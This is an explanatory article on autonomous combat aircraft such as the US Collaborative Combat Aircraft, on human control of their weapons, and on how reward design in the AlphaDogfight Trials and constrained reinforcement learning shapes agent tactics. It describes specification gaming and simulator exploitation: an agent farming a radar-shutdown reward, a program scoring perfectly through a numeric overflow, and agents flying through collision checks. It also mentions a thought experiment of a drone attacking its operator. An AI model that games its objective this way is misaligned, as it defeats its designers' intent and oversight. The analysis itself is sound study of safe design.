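# Autonomous combat aircraft: keeping mission goals within safety, law and the operator's intent

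## What an autonomous combat aircraft decides, and what it can sacrifice

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed armed aircraft whose software chooses some of its maneuvers or tactics. A ground crew flies older military drones, such as the American Predator, over a radio or satellite link. People give an autonomous aircraft a task and some limits, and its software works out the turns, the route and part of the tactics. Several air forces are testing such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

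The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes large jet-powered drones that could fight other aircraft, attack ground targets, jam radars or gather intelligence under the direction of human pilots. Officials estimate each might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. The American fighter fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because of cost, and China has built long-range missiles and dense air defenses. A commander can send a cheaper, uncrewed aircraft into places where a pilot would probably die.

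Software that pursues a goal can sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. An armed aircraft could sacrifice safe flight, compliance with the law of war, or the operator's intent. That intent is what the person directing the aircraft wants achieved and avoided, including what they never wrote down. Engineers, lawyers and commanders try to protect all three at many points, from the wording of the goal to the operator's power to stop an attack. How much protection an aircraft needs depends on which decisions its software makes.

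### Two layers of software

Flight autonomy is the software that flies the aircraft safely along a commanded path. It moves the control surfaces, sets the throttle, and handles taxiing and landing. Mission autonomy is the software that decides how to carry out the assigned task, such as where to search, what formation to fly, and which aircraft should break off to intercept. An error in flight autonomy tends to cause a crash, but mission autonomy can fail while the aircraft flies perfectly.

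The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission autonomy software separately. In June 2026, it ordered aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and put six companies in a pool to supply the software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to pick a main software supplier by summer 2027, and part of what it pays will depend on operators' feedback and performance in combat. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the software connects to the aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* notes that the aircraft maker remains responsible for integration.

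A flight in February 2026 showed that the mission software layer can be swapped in mid-air. Anduril's aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind, mission software from Shield AI, took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, and repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed, according to the company's release, published by ASDNews as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026).

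Engineers can put a check at this boundary. According to Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, an Anduril panelist suggested that the interface could filter out any command that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Such a filter could catch a command to dive into a hillside, but it couldn't detect an attack on the wrong truck, because the aircraft's speed and altitude would be normal.

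Engineers have roughly three ways to produce the decisions themselves:

- Scripted behavior consists of rules that engineers write in advance: if a missile warning sounds, turn away and release decoys. It's predictable, and it has nothing to offer in a situation that nobody foresaw.
- Planning software uses a model of the aircraft and the threats to compare many possible courses of action. It scores each one and picks the best. Engineers write the score, but they don't know beforehand which plan will win.
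- Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator, in which software learns to collect a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into actions. Nobody writes that rule, so engineers have to find out by testing what it does.

One aircraft can use all three methods, for example a script for taxiing, a planner for the route and a learned policy for close combat. Announcements of CCA flights describe what the software did but reveal little about the method. Shield AI claims that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, for instance, but more than one of these methods could do that.

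The most autonomous systems would have what *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, calls full mission autonomy. They would receive a broad goal, then develop and execute their own plan. The paper adds that designers want most CCA-type aircraft to be capable enough to serve as subordinate wingmen to a human, not to fly missions alone.

### The aircraft in December 2026

Two American prototypes are flying, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury (production versions drop the Y). The Vengeance first flew in August 2025, controlled from a ground station. The Fury followed on October 31, and Anduril stressed that nobody was flying it remotely with a stick and throttle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. An Anduril executive told Janes that the operator was "on the loop" but not in it,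 meaning a person watches and can intervene while the aircraft carries out the plan.

Operational crews took over from test pilots for a series of Fury flights in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes how they used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight. In a July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the same unit practiced refueling, rearming and relaunching the Fury, and flew it alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

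Also in July, the Air Force announced the first missile firing by a CCA. A Fury launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The Vengeance fired its own AIM-120 at a digital target in a test that the Air Force announced on November 30. It launched the missile from an internal weapons bay, which the Fury lacks and which helps keep an aircraft hard to see on radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Both tests checked the missile's release, the aircraft's handling and the data link between aircraft and weapon. They provide very little evidence about whether the software can tell a valid target from an invalid one, since the testers supplied the target.

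The autumn tests were more tactical. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level directives from the cockpit, and the onboard software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs first flew in formation in November, with Hivemind carrying out air combat tactics beyond visual range. Two aircraft of each type have since flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually.

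The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous, even though they can take off, fly a mission and land without a pilot, mostly because of how their weapons are controlled. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official account of the July firing, states that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously and that the decision to release one stays exclusively with a human operator. It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true, since a person decides to fire and software carries out the steps that follow. How much control the person has then depends largely on how wide those parameters are, and the release gives no figures.

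The term "autonomous" is used loosely. A US Navy official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, described a test drone flying a mission beyond its operator's sight as "fully autonomous". US government policy on autonomous weapons has its own definitions. The human role may also shrink as the software improves. The Congressional Research Service notes that future CCAs may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than human operators, and suggests that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying on them more.

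Other countries are building comparable aircraft. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, has fired an AIM-120 missile, and in June 2026 it flew with American and allied aircraft in an exercise over the Western Pacific, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft* (2026). Turkey's Kizilelma has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, which goes further than the American firings at digital targets. In Europe, Airbus is fitting its own mission system to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone from the American company Kratos, according to Airbus' *Autonomy meets intelligent teamwork*. Britain has announced a program called Storm Fighter. China and Sweden are experimenting with having one operator command several drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter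 drone*.

### One mission against air defenses

Suppose an F-22 pilot leads two CCAs toward a surface-to-air missile battery that finds its targets with a truck-mounted radar. Tom's Hardware gives hunting air defenses as an example of a task a pilot might hand to a drone. The mission below is invented, but most of its steps resemble something in the tests so far or in the plans for Emerald Flag, which deals with airborne threats.

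1. Before takeoff, people decide. Planners choose the search area, the airspace to avoid and the conditions for using weapons, and an operator loads the plan.
2. For takeoff and transit, a person gives the start command and flight autonomy does the rest. Mission autonomy arranges the formation. In a test in Texas that Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes, four Anduril drones sorted themselves into a defensive patrol after takeoff, and a human then ordered one of them to leave it.
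3. The pilot decides on the task and orders one CCA to find the radar. Software translates the order into headings, altitudes and sensor settings.
4. During the search, the software decides. Flying closer gives a better fix on the radar and a greater chance of a missile in return. The pilot is busy flying another aircraft and won't review each turn.
5. The software detects a signal, builds a track and proposes a label: hostile radar. Someone then has to judge that it is a valid target. Public accounts are least clear at this step. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) lists it among the things that "the system" must do at Emerald Flag, and mentions human authorization only for the attack itself.
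6. The pilot decides which aircraft should attack and whether to fire. Software runs the launch sequence.
7. On the way out, software picks the escape route, and the operator can order the aircraft home. If the link has failed by then, the aircraft has only the instructions it already carries.

A person makes the most serious decision here, at step 6. By then, software has chosen where to look, what to show on the pilot's screen and how to label it. It has also chosen the aircraft's position, which determines how many seconds the pilot has to think. A bad objective can therefore do harm at step 4 or 5, even if the pilot has perfect control over the trigger.

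### What an optimizer leaves out

An objective is the quantity or condition that the software is built to achieve. In reinforcement learning, designers express it as a reward, a number that the system receives for what it does and that serves as a proxy for what they want. The software can sometimes score well in a way the designers did not want, which is called specification gaming. For example, if designers reward the software each time the enemy radar stops transmitting, it could learn to fly in until the radar crew switches off, retreat until they switch on again, and repeat this for as long as the fuel lasts. It would earn a very high score while leaving the air-defence battery in place.

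Subtracting a penalty from the software's reward can discourage bad behavior, but a large enough gain can always outweigh the penalty. Suppose that disabling a radar earns 100 points and crossing airspace that the commander has closed loses 50. A route through the closed airspace has a 90 percent chance of success, so its expected score is 90 − 50 = 40. A detour has a 45 percent chance and scores 45, so the software takes the detour, as intended. If somebody then raises the radar's value to 200, the shortcut scores 180 − 50 = 130 and the detour scores 90, so the software crosses the closed airspace even though the penalty hasn't changed. A hard constraint prevents this by removing every route through the closed airspace before the scoring begins. The drawback is that the software will respect the limit even when the commander would have wanted an exception.

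Both remedies cover only what somebody thought to write down. Anything that appears in neither the objective nor a constraint has a weight of zero. If one plan has an 81 percent chance of success and another has 80, the software picks the first, however much harm that plan does to things nobody listed. The software can do this without malice or any representation of the harm. (The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its own operator was a thought experiment, and even in the story the drone did not act from malice.) A human wingman given an equally brief order would fill in the rest from training and common sense. Better search can make the problem worse, because a planner that examines more plans is more likely to find the rare plan that gains a percentage point by wrecking something unlisted.

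The first thing the software can sacrifice is safe flight. The CCA at step 4 can hide from the radar by flying very low behind a ridge, or reach a better angle by cutting close in front of the pilot's F-22. Either may slightly raise the chance of success. If the objective counts only the radar, the software will accept a large risk of hitting the ground or the F-22 for that small gain.

When the truck parks beside an apartment building, an attack could harm civilians. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare them and to weigh the expected harm against the military gain. If the aircraft waits ten minutes, the truck might drive clear of the building, but it might also escape. Software that ranks options by the chance of destroying the radar will put "fire now" at the top. The pilot can still refuse, but may never learn that waiting was possible if shown only that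 option and a countdown.

The operator's intent is harder because the right answer varies from day to day. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026), a paper on teams of uncrewed aircraft that must get past hostile pursuers, assigns each aircraft a role as primary, escort or decoy. Its stated aim is to maximize the chance of mission success, even if the enemy catches one or more of the lower-value aircraft. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft flying alone gets through 60 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.4 aircraft. With two decoys to draw the pursuers away, it gets through 80 percent of the time, but each decoy has a 70 percent chance of being caught, so the expected loss rises to 1.6 aircraft. The second plan is better by the measure of mission success. It may also be what the pilot wants, since cheap aircraft exist partly so that commanders can accept losing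 them. But the pilot may be counting on the decoys for cover on the flight home and may not have thought to say so.

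## Writing the mission objective

A flight leader can tell a wingman to win the fight and come home, but a learning system needs the mission written as a formula that scores each moment of the flight. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2019 and 2020, show what such formulas look like in air combat and what they can leave out. One of the leading teams published its formulas, so readers can work through the arithmetic.

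### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Dogfighting is air combat at such close range that the pilots can see each other. DARPA wanted to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that AI could quickly learn to dogfight, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Eight teams entered its contest with software pilots, or agents, that flew simulated F-16 fighters one against one. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the teams' agents first fought agents from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the contest, then each other. In the final, in August 2020, the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then won all five rounds against an experienced F-16 pilot, known only by the call sign Banger.

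In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger. But the simulation helped the agent by supplying the opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, which no radar does. It also simplified the gun, so that an agent did damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet from the agent's nose, without having to pull a trigger. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, agreed in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the agent had a great advantage, and said the point was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

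Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, who then can't shoot back. Heron's agent turned straight toward its opponent, fired head-on and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The rules for practice combat forbid this. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a later edition of those rules, requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in most practice fights. It also requires an attacker to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail once the two are within 9,000 feet. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the contest would have broken the second rule, even if the aircraft stayed more than 500 feet apart.

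### How the score favored head-on attacks

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the Lockheed Martin agent and give the contest's damage formula. With the opponent in the cone at a distance of d feet, where d is between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

and it was zero at any other distance. A shot from 2,000 feet therefore did 0.4 units of damage per second, a shot from 1,000 feet did 0.8, and a shot from 500 feet did 1.0. The most valuable place to shoot from was the exact edge of the training limit.

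An agent gained nothing by going closer than 500 feet, but if it kept its aim on its opponent until that distance, it could hardly avoid going closer. Two jets flying toward each other, each at 700 feet per second, close the last 500 feet in about a third of a second. In that time, a turn at nine times the force of gravity moves an aircraft sideways by less than 20 feet. Pope and colleagues say that a fight ended when time ran out or one aircraft lost all its health, and they mention no penalty for a near miss or a collision.

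A head-on attack exposes both aircraft equally, so it benefits only the one with the better aim. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, that the company had trained its agent to fly smoothly. When the two aircraft were nose to nose, Heron's could keep its opponent in the cone during the fractions of a second when the other agent's aim slipped.

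Nobody at Heron had asked for this tactic. Darcey told Overt Defense that the reward was simple, based mainly on the distance to the target and the angle between the target and the aircraft's nose. Heron trained its agents in a league where they fought one another. Darcey guesses that once all the agents had mastered the classic maneuvers, their fights kept ending in draws, and the agents that chanced on the head-on shot began to win. Heron then picked the winners.

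The Lockheed Martin agent shows more exactly how one term in a reward can change a tactic. It had three policies that could each fly the aircraft and a fourth, the policy selector, that chose between them ten times a second. The team trained one policy to get behind the opponent. Its reward included a relative-position term of about +1 for pointing straight at the opponent from behind, 0 from the side and −1 from the front. For the other two, the "shooters", the team replaced that term with a penalty that depended only on how far the nose pointed away from the opponent, so a perfectly aimed aircraft received no penalty, whichever side it attacked from. The shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The new term no longer scored frontal attacks lower than attacks from behind, though it gave them no bonus.

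The selector's reward later changed in the same way. Early versions of the selector lost points for not being behind the opponent, but from the seventh version on, it lost points only for poor aim. With the seventh version, the agent's margin of wins over losses across 300 test fights rose from 95 to 111. The team added a third flying policy at the same time, so the new reward may not explain the improvement.

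Even so, in the final, Lockheed Martin's agent broke off its attacks at about 800 feet, while Heron's kept closing in. Lockheed Martin's agent landed 7 percent more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. If two aircraft close at a steady speed, about 23 percent of the damage available on a head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. Pope and colleagues suspect their training was responsible. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health to make fights last longer, which may have led the agent to prioritize its next position over immediate damage.

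Their formulas suggest another cause. The table compares the contest's damage with the selector's reward at several distances when both aircraft aim accurately.

| Distance (feet) | Contest damage per second | Selector's reward for its own shot | Selector's cost for the enemy's shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

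Inside 1,000 feet, the reward for shooting almost disappears while the penalty for being shot at barely changes. The rewards for the three flying policies have the same pattern. Breaking off at 800 feet therefore made sense under the agent's reward, though it was a bad move under the contest's scoring. It was also the safer way to fly, although the published account doesn't suggest that the team chose the reward curve for safety.

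The contest's score alone gives a beginner little to learn from, because an agent flying at random almost never gets its opponent into the two-degree-wide cone that earns points. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps that lead toward the goal, such as turning toward the opponent. Pope and colleagues considered shaping necessary and valued it as a way to build in what pilots know. DeMay and colleagues were warier, noting that it tends to encourage unintended behavior and can keep an agent from finding the best strategy. They trained their own agents by combining practice against earlier copies of the agent with a series of gradually harder tasks.

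Both groups were partly right, but reward shaping doesn't explain most of what happened. The contest's own damage formula favored close head-on shots, so an agent trained on the raw score would have had the same incentive.

### A penalty for flying low

The contest enforced one safety limit. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that represented the ground, lost the match. Lockheed Martin's team added a penalty to keep its agent well above that height. The selector lost almost no points per step at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200, with a maximum of 4.

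A good gun shot, however, earned up to about 5 points. At 1,200 feet, an agent with the enemy in its sights and no threat from enemy fire would collect roughly 5 − 4 = 1 point per step. By that calculation alone, flying dangerously low was worthwhile whenever it produced a shot.

Other parts of the design discouraged low flight. The agent lost the match at 1,000 feet, which ended its chance to earn more reward. This was a weaker deterrent for an agent that was already losing, because it could expect less further reward. The selector also couldn't move the controls itself, and could only choose among three policies that had each learned to avoid the deck. Under each policy, a gun shot alone earned fewer points than the altitude penalty took away. The shot earned 3 points under two of the policies and at most about 3.7 under the most aggressive one.

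The test results fit this explanation. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final lost none of its 300 test fights by hitting the deck. A later version, whose selector had no altitude penalty, lost three that way. Of two comparable versions with the penalty, one lost none and the other lost three. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the selector's own penalty seems to have made little difference. One line of a reward function can give a misleading idea of how the whole system will behave.

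Heron had a worse problem with altitude at first. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials its agents hit the ground almost half the time when they were on the defensive. Heron focused on eliminating these crashes for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down close to the ground, apparently hoping to exploit the old weakness, but the agent didn't crash.

The teams worked hard on altitude because a mistake there lost the match, but they did not guard against breaking the 500-foot separation limit because doing so had no consequences. One Lockheed Martin policy did include a penalty for getting too close, but its purpose was to stop the aircraft from overshooting an opponent it was chasing.

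### Were the head-on attacks a failure?

The agents broke safety rules that their designers had not given them. Aviation Week reports that the simulation left out both the 500-foot bubble and the limit on gun angles, and that both aircraft routinely broke them in the fights against Banger. A pilot who flies through the bubble in training knows the rule and disregards it, whereas the agents' violations came from the designers' omission.

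It is also unclear whether anyone would want the rule in a war. The limits would not apply in real air combat, according to Aviation Week. The U.S. Navy's training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* warns that a pilot who keeps 500 feet away on a head-on pass may fly directly into the enemy's weapons envelope. Banger said that practicing under the rules had built habits that the AI could exploit, and that in a war against a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". On this view, the agent had found a legitimate tactic that training discourages people from using.

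There are good reasons to doubt that the tactic would work as well outside the simulator. The Navy commander in The War Zone thought it a low-probability shot for a human pilot, who would have about three seconds to aim while trying to avoid a collision. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine, a risk the damage formula did not include. Darcey said that if Heron's agent expected a human wingman to make the same head-on passes, the human wouldn't do it, and the agent would respond badly.

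I think the right separation limit depends on the situation. An uncrewed aircraft practicing against crewed jets has to stay 500 feet away, but the same aircraft in a war might do better to go closer. The contest's successor program later put learned agents into a real F-16, where a collision could kill someone. Any fixed separation value in the objective would be wrong in some of these situations.

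Designers can also use a measure that is closer to the mission than gun damage. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposes training an agent for long-range missile combat with an index that estimates the probability of success on a defensive patrol. An agent that earns points for damage can gain by chasing a retreating enemy far from the area it should be guarding. A good patrol index should remove that incentive. The short paper presents a plan without results, and a measure of mission success would still omit any harm that doesn't affect the mission, so designers have to account for those harms in some other way.

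### Penalties and constrained optimization

In this invented example, an agent can fight in two ways. If it presses its head-on attacks, it wins 80 percent of its fights and violates the 500-foot limit in 30 percent of them. If it breaks off early, it wins 60 percent and violates the limit in 2 percent.

With a weighted penalty, the designer gives a win 1 point and subtracts w points for a fight in which the agent breaks the limit. Pressing then scores 0.80 − 0.30w on average, and breaking off scores 0.60 − 0.02w. The two are equal when w is about 0.71. With a smaller penalty the agent learns to press, and with a larger one it learns to break off. Penalties are simple and can be graded, so that passing at 50 feet loses more points than passing at 450. But they guarantee only the best total for the chosen weights. The designer learns how often the agent will break the limit only after training,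 and, as with the radar and the closed airspace, raising the value of a win can make the agent favor pressing again.

Constrained optimization starts from the other end. The designer decides how much of the bad outcome is tolerable, and the software looks for the best policy within that limit. In symbols, where π is a policy, R(π) its expected reward, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

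If d is 0.05, the agent may violate the 500-foot rule in 5 percent of fights. Pressing every time would violate it in 30 percent, which is over the limit. Breaking off every time is allowed, but the agent wins more often if it presses in about 11 percent of fights, chosen at random, and breaks off in the rest. This policy violates the rule in exactly 5 percent of fights and wins about 62 percent. An optimizer will generally commit as many violations as the limit allows if there is anything to gain from them.

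The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the limit back into a single formula, the Lagrangian. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control*, a paper on self-driving cars, gives it in a form equivalent to this one (*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses slightly different letters):

L(π, λ) = −R(π) + λ(C(π) − d)

Training searches for the policy that minimizes L and the value of λ, zero or above, that maximizes it. In practice, λ is an automatically adjusted penalty weight. The software flies a batch of simulated fights and measures the average cost, then raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under. It then trains the policy further with the new weight and repeats the cycle.

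In the example, λ would settle near 0.71, the weight at which pressing and breaking off are equally good. If the commander doubled the value of a win and the agent trained again, λ would rise to about 1.43 and the violations would stay at 5 percent, which is the main advantage over a fixed penalty. A pilot or safety official can also give an acceptable rate of violations more easily than an exchange rate between near misses and victories. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a high final λ means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to keep violations down, so a designer can see which limits reduce reward the most.

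This kind of constraint limits an average, so it is not a hard constraint on any single fight. How much it permits depends on how designers define the average. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), which trains drones to fly safely to a destination, limits the expected average cost per step. Applied to a five-minute dogfight with ten decisions a second, a limit of 1 percent of steps would permit 30 steps, or three seconds, inside the 500-foot bubble. At the closing speed used earlier, the agent could fly head-on through the middle of the bubble four times and still satisfy the constraint.

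The definition of cost can also hide how serious a violation is. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses several constrained-learning methods as baselines and gives the agent a cost of 1 for every state that violates the safety condition. Under this definition, a pass at 499 feet counts the same as one at 10 feet.

Some researchers want a limit that holds in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that limiting the total cost of a flight can't guarantee safety at each moment of it. But an aircraft can be in infinitely many states, and in theory each one needs its own multiplier, λ. A neural network can supply the multipliers, but it has to learn them from examples. It may be wrong about situations that were rare in training, and an enemy will try to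 create them. An agent that broke the limit in 5 percent of fights against its training opponents might do so far more often against a pilot who flies differently. This is one reason engineers also put a separate override on the aircraft.

### Strict priorities

A designer who doesn't want to trade any safety for victory can rank the objectives. The software then compares its options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If separation ranks first and winning second, the software won't choose an option with even one extra near miss, however many victories it would bring. Ranking gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty or an average limit.

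A strict ranking is also too strong to use in its pure form. Suppose the agent that can press its attack or break off can also refuse to fight. Refusing wins nothing but never breaks the limit, and since 0 percent is better than 2 percent, refusing always ranks first. In real problems, two options hardly ever tie exactly on safety, so the objectives lower down the list have almost no influence. Designers can get around this by treating every risk below some threshold, such as 5 percent, as equally good. But the agent then has to win as much as it can while keeping its violations under that threshold, which is the constrained problem again, and designers still have to choose the number.

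Engineers use priorities more often to order rules than to order values. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes behavior transition networks, which are scripts that switch from one action to another when a condition becomes true. If several conditions are true at once, the script checks them in a fixed order. A rule to turn away when too close can be placed first so that it interrupts an attack in progress. Like other scripts, these networks are predictable but cover only the conditions that somebody wrote, and they depend on sensors to detect those conditions.

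Gorton and colleagues also discuss multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each aim. A fighter pilot, for example, has to consider fuel, risk, and staying hidden while using sensors. Separate rewards let designers see what a policy gives up on each aim, but somebody still has to decide which combination to accept.

In combat, an opponent can exploit any firm limit on separation. If an aircraft always turns away at 1,000 feet, an enemy who knows this can fly straight at it and wait for it to turn. The contest provided some evidence of this. Banger thought the AI benefited from human reluctance to risk a collision, and Lockheed Martin's agent, which broke off at 800 feet, usually didn't survive the first exchange with Heron's.

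The mission objective should probably treat friendly and enemy aircraft differently. A firm minimum distance from friendly aircraft has little downside, because friendly forces have no reason to exploit it. Distance from an enemy is a tactical matter, and a commander may want to decide before each mission how much weight to give it.

### Learning the objective from pilots

Pilots know a lot that they would struggle to write as a formula. The traditional method is to interview them, model what they do and program the model, but Gorton and colleagues point out that knowledge can get lost at each step. It may be easier to show pilots some flying and ask what they think of it. Lockheed Martin's team did this informally. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the agent's fights, and the team changed the reward until they were satisfied.

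Preference-based reward learning turns this into a procedure. An evaluator watches two flights and says which is better. The software then searches for a reward that would explain the answers. It needs an assumption about how preferences relate to reward, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest form, if flight A has a total reward of R(A) and flight B has R(B), the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

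1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two flights have equal rewards, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. A 1-point lead for flight A raises the probability of picking A to 73 percent, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95 percent. The model therefore allows for some inconsistent answers, especially when the flights are about equally good. Once the software has a reward that fits the evaluator's answers, it can train a policy on it in the usual way.

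*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried this on simulated jets. A companion paper, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), describes the tasks, in which one jet has to maneuver relative to another, for instance by keeping formation with it. The researchers built the reward from 30 measurable features of the flight, which they chose with the help of aerospace engineers. They used a program with a known scoring rule as the evaluator instead of a pilot. This let them check how well the method recovered the rule, but not how well it would work with real pilots, who get tired and disagree with each other. They also did not claim that their simulator was realistic.

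Their setup also made the problem easier by including every feature that the programmed evaluator used in the list of 30, so a perfect answer was possible in principle. A pilot may care about something that isn't on the list. If the features included aim and speed but nothing related to the distance between the aircraft, the software couldn't learn the 500-foot rule from any number of comparisons. It also couldn't learn the rule if none of the flights the pilot watched contained a near miss. At best, a learned reward agrees with the judgments people gave about the kinds of flying they saw.

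Software can also learn from recordings of pilots, and in this case it would pick up the training rules without anyone writing them down. Pilots don't practice head-on gun attacks, so the recordings would contain none. That is useful for an aircraft that flies alongside people, but it could be a handicap in a war, because the software would have copied a restriction meant for peacetime. The Navy commander in The War Zone said that most human aviators also don't have the head-on shot in their combat habits, because they can't train for it.

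Asking pilots directly would help only if the questions were specific enough. Banger was uncomfortable with the idea of personally taking a head-on shot but would have been delighted for an uncrewed aircraft to take it. If a pilot like Banger were shown two recordings and asked which was better, they would first need to know whether the fight was practice or war and whether anyone was in the cockpit.

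## Training in simulation and moving to real flight

Learning software needs far more practice than a real aircraft could provide, whichever objective its designers choose. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, puts its agents through millions of simulated dogfights a day, according to its *Autonomy for the World*. If each fight lasted five minutes, a real jet would have to fly nonstop for more than nine years to complete one million. The software can also crash in a simulator without destroying an aircraft.

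A simulator only approximates the physics of flight, and it contains only the situations its designers put in. If the physics is wrong, the software can learn to exploit the error. If the range of situations is too narrow, the software can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

In 1997, the researcher Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the programs that score best and makes altered copies of them. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

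Lehman and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), retell the story and explain what had gone wrong. The simulator stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. A program that braked with enormous force could therefore get a perfect score, because the simulator recorded no force at all. On a real carrier, it would have been a disaster. (The software only controlled the brakes, and only in simulation. It never flew an aircraft.)

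An engineer who ran that simulator a few hundred times with sensible settings might never have noticed the error. A search tries a huge number of settings, most of them not sensible, and keeps whichever score best, so it tends to end up with settings where an error raises the score.

Something similar could happen in air combat. Suppose a simulator updates the positions of two jets ten times a second and records a collision if they are within 50 feet of each other at an update. Two jets closing head-on at 1,400 feet per second get 140 feet closer between updates, but a perfectly aimed collision keeps them within 50 feet for only 100 feet of travel, so about 29 percent of such collisions would go unrecorded. At twice the closing speed, 64 percent would. An agent that earns points for close head-on shots could learn to speed up and fly straight through its opponent.

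Designers can fix such errors once they find them, or keep the agent away from conditions that the simulator models badly. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small winged drone to intercept other drones. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and stalled flight is difficult to model. The team penalized the agent for approaching a stall, and ended the training run if the angle passed 60 degrees, instead of trying to model stalled flight accurately. The agent therefore had little to gain from stalling in the simulator.

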